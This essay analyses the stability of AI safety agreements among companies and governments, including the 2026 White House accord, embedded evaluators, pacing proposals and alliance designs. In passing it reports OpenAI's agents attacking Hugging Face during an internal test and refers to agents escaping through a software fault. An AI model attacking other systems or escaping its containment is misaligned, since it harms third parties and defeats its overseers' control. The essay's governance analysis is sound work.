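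Most of these statements offer little reassurance, because a government could make them whether or not they were true, but both sides can use the meetings to negotiate something stronger. Abiri (2026) suggests in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries made the same tests compulsory for all their developers, each would have less reason to fear an accident at the other's companies. Each would still have to judge what the other government might do with a model that passed.

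## Agreements and alliances among companies and governments

If the United States and China both required the same tests, each would benefit from the other's testing but might be tempted to go easy on its own developers. Companies that agree on safety measures face a similar temptation. Whether an agreement lasts depends on what each member would gain by leaving it or quietly ignoring it.

### The stability test

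A member stays in an agreement if it does better by staying than by leaving while the others remain. For example, four firms might each spend 3 on better controls. Each firm's controls give all four a benefit of 2, because an accident at one firm damages trust in the whole industry. If all four spend the money, each gets 8 and nets 5. A firm that leaves spends nothing and still gets 6 from the other three, so it does better by leaving.

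| Firms that pay | Net gain of each member | Gain of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

A member gains 1 by leaving, no matter how many others pay. Members therefore leave until nobody pays, and each firm gets nothing instead of the 5 it could have had.

A government can keep firms from staying out of an agreement by giving members an extra benefit worth at least 1 unit, such as free help defending their models against hackers. It can also charge outsiders at least 1 unit, which costs the government little if every firm joins.

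Alternatively, the agreement could bind only if all four firms join. A firm that left would then get nothing instead of 6, so it would stay. But this lets the least willing firm block the whole agreement, and firms may not believe the threat to dissolve it. If one firm left, the other three could still net 3 each by continuing the agreement, and a firm that expected this would leave. If the agreement needed only three members, three firms would join, because each would know that its departure would end the agreement, and the fourth would get 6 without joining.

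The economist Scott Barrett applied a similar test to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In his model, a treaty achieves a high degree of cooperation only when countries would gain little more from full cooperation than from none. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that an agreement requires very little.

A firm can also sign and then skip the controls, which saves it the 3 and lets it keep any benefit reserved for members. Write *c* for the cost of the controls, *b* for what a firm gains from its own controls, *s* for what it would lose if others found out that it had skipped them, and *p* for the chance that they find out. It complies when

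*p* × *s* ≥ *c* − *b*.

In the example, *c* − *b* is 1. If others find out only half the time, the firm must stand to lose at least 2.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg drafted it after talking with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for Xi Jinping, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to press reports that Stan (2026) summarises in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*.

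Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of duties:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
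- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

The first duty has an advantage over a power to block releases because it covers training as well as released products. The accord originally had no penalties or timetable. CNA, citing a White House statement, reported that the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December and set dates.

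| Deadline | What the companies undertook |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they will introduce the technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

A company could meet all of these deadlines without becoming much safer. The White House named cybersecurity and biosecurity among the "critical areas" that the controls should cover, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The full definition was still undecided after the meeting, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord also doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single testing method.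 A company can look for a lenient auditor, and a committee of its own directors judges its compliance.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the lunch where the others signed, but did not sign it themselves, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No European or Chinese developer signed it either.

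A government shouldn't read too much into a company's absence from an agreement. Microsoft and Amazon both signed the EU's whole code of practice, and Microsoft also lets CAISI test its models. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the EU code and drafted the American accord, which no regulator enforces, though it may have had good objections to the code.

By the stability test, the accord will probably hold while it requires little of the companies. Hiring an auditor is a small expense for companies of this size, so *c* is low and they have little reason to leave. The accord would be less stable if an auditor advised a company to hold back a model that its competitors were about to match, because *c* would then be very large and the company would risk only embarrassment and the president's goodwill by refusing. That goodwill can be valuable, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed,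 but it depends on many things besides safety.

The accord mentions that lawmakers might later turn its measures into "laws or regulations", and that possibility could give the companies more to lose by leaving. Suppose a law would lower each firm's payoff in the example by 2. If Congress would pass it after a single breach, a firm that left would get 4 instead of 6, so it would do better to stay and get 5. If Congress would overlook the first breach, the first firm to leave would still get 6.

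Officials weaken that threat if they act as though the problem were solved. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as mission accomplished, while Amodei called it only "a start". The task force may also be short-lived. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. That period ends around 12 February, less than two weeks after the last deadline. If no other body takes over, by March nobody in government may be checking whether the auditors found anything.

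The administration could strengthen the accord without waiting for Congress. It could publish the auditors' names and what they can access, and buy AI services only from companies whose auditors report that the controls work. Losing federal business would raise *s*, at least for companies that sell a lot to the government.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei had proposed something more demanding on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he means slowing progress enough for safety work to keep up, without stopping it. He set out three steps:

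1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators would verify that the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they could check this "at the level of nuts and bolts". An evaluator who works at the company every day is more likely to notice a skipped test than an outside auditor who visits once a year and sees what the company has prepared.

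Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic adopted the first step alone and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. With the numbers from the four-firm example, two members would each net 1, while one that withdrew would get 2. The commitment is therefore stable only if hosting evaluators brings a company a benefit of at least 1 that its competitors don't share.

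Amodei thinks responsible practices do bring such benefits. According to thezvi, Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. thezvi likes the idea but notes that a candidate who wants to fit in may name a practice that didn't affect their decision. His bigger objection is that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

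OpenAI's quick promise fits Amodei's account of companies copying each other. But it came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when the company had other reasons to look careful.

Evaluators may be most useful for keeping other agreements stable. If they raise the chance of discovering a breach from 50 to 90 percent, the potential loss needed to deter a member of the four-firm agreement from breaching it falls from 2 to 1.1. Amodei similarly argues that voluntary standards will work better if evaluators can verify them.

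Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic intends the access to be permanent. A company can still change its mind, as Anthropic did about its pledge to pause. California requires large developers to follow their published safety policies, so a promise of access might have some legal force for as long as it stayed in those policies. A government could also ask a company to let evaluators report to a regulator, and to tell the regulator why it dismissed an evaluator.

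The second step is harder for companies to take alone. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law is the likely obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to delay their products can look like a cartel. A government could permit agreements on safety tests and training speed, with a regulator present at the meetings, while still forbidding agreements on prices.

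People who endorse pacing mean different things by it. Elon Musk supported Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test.

### The pacing letter

A public statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. By the end of the month more than 1,100 people had signed it, almost half of them from Anthropic and most of the others from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

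The letter asks Washington to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools the world would need to pace AI development later (Fortune, 2026). It doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford, a critic of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the companies to have that option, with support from a third party.

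The letter requires nothing, so nobody has to leave it, and it easily passes the stability test. For the same reason, it isn't evidence that the signatories' employers would accept a limit. It matters because of what it requests. If governments could reliably measure how fast a company was training its models, companies could promise to slow down, and others could check whether they had.

### Abandonment and entrapment

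The political scientist Glenn Snyder described in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) two fears that governments have about their allies. They fear abandonment, in which an ally leaves or fails to help when needed, and entrapment, in which an ally drags them into a conflict over interests they don't share. A state can reduce the risk of abandonment by committing itself more firmly to its ally, but the ally may then take more risks because it feels sure of support.

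Suppose a country depends on American models. It would lose 20 units if the United States cut it off (abandonment) and 40 if it were drawn into an American conflict with China (entrapment). With a loose commitment, it faces a 40 percent chance of abandonment and a 5 percent chance of entrapment, for an expected loss of 10. With a moderate commitment, the chances are 20 and 10 percent, and the expected loss falls to 8. With a very firm commitment, they are 10 and 25 percent, and the expected loss rises to 12.

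Allies have recently had reason to fear abandonment. The Commerce Department's June controls led Anthropic to switch off two models, and an allied hospital or ministry that relied on them would have lost access for 18 days. Entrapment is more speculative for now, but a country that hosts large American datacentres could become a target if China ever tried to sabotage American AI projects, even if the host had no say in what the Americans were training there.

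Snyder also pointed out that a state's behaviour towards its adversary affects its allies. Firmness reassures an ally that fears abandonment but alarms one that fears entrapment, and conciliation does the reverse. Trump agreed with Xi in September to continue talks on AI, and about a week later The Star ran an article titled *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). An ally that watched both events could reasonably fear either abandonment or entrapment.

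### Three designs for a coalition of states

Cullen O'Keefe's 2024 proposal "Chips for Peace" is named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", which offered countries peaceful nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and restricting non-members' access to essential inputs such as chips, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

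Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in a partnership between governments and companies. The proposal also includes an international agency to certify each country's regulation and a rule that countries without certified regulation can't import advanced chips.

Another approach is multi-sovereign deterrence, in which several governments jointly threaten any project that exceeds an agreed limit. They could do this without building AI together or trusting each other's developers, and the threat could cover projects in their own countries.

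| | Chips for Peace | US-led allied partnership | Multi-sovereign deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States that regulate frontier AI | The United States, its allies and their companies | Any states that agree on the line, possibly including rivals |
| Benefit of joining | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | A share in the leading project | Protection from a dangerous project elsewhere |
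| Enforcement | Loss of chips | Joint control of the project; chip restrictions | Joint sanctions, or sabotage as a last resort |
| Outsiders | Lose access to essential inputs | Stay outside the project; may import chips if their regulation is certified | Face the same threat as members |

Chips for Peace does well on the stability test for most countries, because a country that can't make advanced chips would lose access to them if it left. It does less well for the United States, which designs many of the chips, so other countries can't threaten to cut it off in the same way. Its partners have some leverage, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan control essential steps in making chips, but using that leverage would hurt their own industries.

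In Belfield's partnership, the companies would stop racing each other, at least on the largest training runs. Governments would jointly control the project. But they would lose the chance to compare A's safety work with C's, and one serious mistake or theft would affect everyone. A rival might also see a single allied project as a bid for a decisive strategic advantage.

A joint threat has the opposite problem, because stopping a dangerous project protects every country, including those that didn't help. Each member would prefer that another imposed the sanctions and suffered the retaliation. Members could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on sanctions that all of them must impose on the same day. If members could also punish a project on their own, it would be harder to assure the project that it would not be punished as long as it complied.

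Hatz's review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance includes some warnings about such clubs. In one of these works, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between them and everyone else. Boudreaux and colleagues compare two nuclear cases. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty was more successful, in their view, because by then both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

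Boudreaux and colleagues therefore doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would be. Two cases can't establish a rule, and chips, unlike uranium, have countless ordinary uses. Still, China would have an obvious reason to see Chips for Peace as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Setting terms that a Chinese developer could meet, and stating what it would receive in return, would weaken this objection.

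### What allies did in 2026

The arrangements of 2026 fall well short of these designs. Britain's AISI tests American models before release, so it learns directly what they can do. Washington has since dropped its request to withhold new models from AISI, but the request showed that this access is not guaranteed.

The US Department of Commerce's *The AI Prosperity Compact* opens with economic aims, including higher productivity, new factories and help for small businesses. Governments could use benefits like these to hold a safety coalition together by making them conditional on testing and security. A country that receives them unconditionally has no additional reason to regulate its developers.

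Each part of O'Keefe's design already exists somewhere. The EU regulates frontier models, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. But the United States restricts these exports mainly because China is a rival. Even if China passed a strict AI safety law, it would have no promise that the controls would end.

### Whether to admit less trusted members

A coalition also has to decide whether to include a developer like C. If C joins, the other members learn more about its accidents, and it has to adopt at least the minimum controls. But the other members can set higher standards and share secrets more safely without C.

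Suppose C has a 30 percent chance of causing a loss of 100 if it stays outside the alliance and a 20 percent chance if it joins. Admitting it reduces the expected loss by 10. But members share a method of detecting intrusions, and C has a 15 percent chance of leaking it if admitted. If members would lose 40 from a leak, the expected loss from a leak is 6 and they should admit C. If they would lose 80, it is 12 and they should keep C out.

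The members can often avoid this choice by admitting C to only part of the agreement. C could report accidents, receive warnings about others' accidents and follow the minimum standards without learning how the detection method works. This would keep most of the saving and avoid most of the danger, which comes from sharing the method.

Jeffrey Ding's research on nuclear safety, which Hatz describes, suggests where to draw that boundary. Ding studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that more complex safety technologies required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A warning that agents escaped through a particular kind of software fault is simple enough to send to D, but teaching D's engineers to secure a whole training system would reveal much more about A's own.

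Limiting an alliance to a few members may not keep its secrets for long. Toby Ord, another researcher in Hatz's review, points out that Soviet spies infiltrated even the American atomic bomb project. He expects the main ideas behind powerful AI to leak despite similar security, leaving rivals close behind. This is a reason not to exclude a developer merely to protect general ideas, though model weights and specific defences still need protection.

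Wide membership can also weaken the standards. Zuckerberg described the White House accord as something "that the whole industry could come to", and its vague wording probably made that easier. If every member has a veto, C can demand weaker controls as a condition of joining. The founding members can limit this by setting the standards first and letting C join on those terms, or by deciding later changes by majority vote. They also need a way to suspend a member without dissolving the agreement, or C will be able to ignore its duties once it has joined.

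### Accommodating one rival to isolate another

Sometimes a government only wants to keep a rival from joining a more dangerous one, and doesn't need the rival in its own alliance. Timothy Crawford uses the term "wedge strategies" for attempts to prevent or break up a hostile alliance. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011), he argues that the wedge strategies most likely to have large effects rely on selective accommodation, which means offering concessions to one potential adversary while remaining firm with another.

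Crawford examines two cases from the 1930s. Britain tried to accommodate Italy, including by recognising its conquest of Ethiopia, to keep it from siding with Germany. Italy still allied with Germany in 1939 and entered the war in 1940. Germany was more successful in August 1939, when it offered the Soviet Union territory in eastern Europe and kept it from joining Britain and France. But Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later, so a state that receives such an offer also has reason to be suspicious.

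A government could try something similar with a third country that has large datacentres and is considering a partnership with D. It might sell that country more chips on condition that it keeps D's engineers out. Keeping a country neutral should generally be easier than persuading it to join sanctions against D, because neutrality requires it to give up less.

A government could apply the same approach to a company. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that C will move its research to D's country, which would cost the government 40. The expected loss is 12, so a concession that costs 5 and keeps C at home is worthwhile. Suppose that A and B, which never intended to move, then see this and make the same threat. If the government gives each of them the same concession, it pays 15 to avoid a loss of 12 and teaches every developer to threaten to leave. It can avoid this by offering C something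 that only C needs, or by offering every developer the same published terms from the start.

If the government keeps C at home by exempting it from safety tests, it prevents a partnership with D but makes an accident at C more likely. Concessions such as a tax reduction or help with electricity supply would affect safety less.

Other governments may also react badly. An ally that has refused profitable sales to D will resent seeing a less loyal country rewarded, and may fear abandonment. D's government may see the offer as part of an attempt to encircle it. The country that receives the chips could take them and work with D anyway, so the government offering them should deliver them in stages and keep the power to stop deliveries.

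Efforts to keep rivals from allying may achieve less in AI than in older kinds of rivalry. Even if US concessions kept the Russian government from working with China's, Russian engineers could still download any model that a Chinese company released with open weights.
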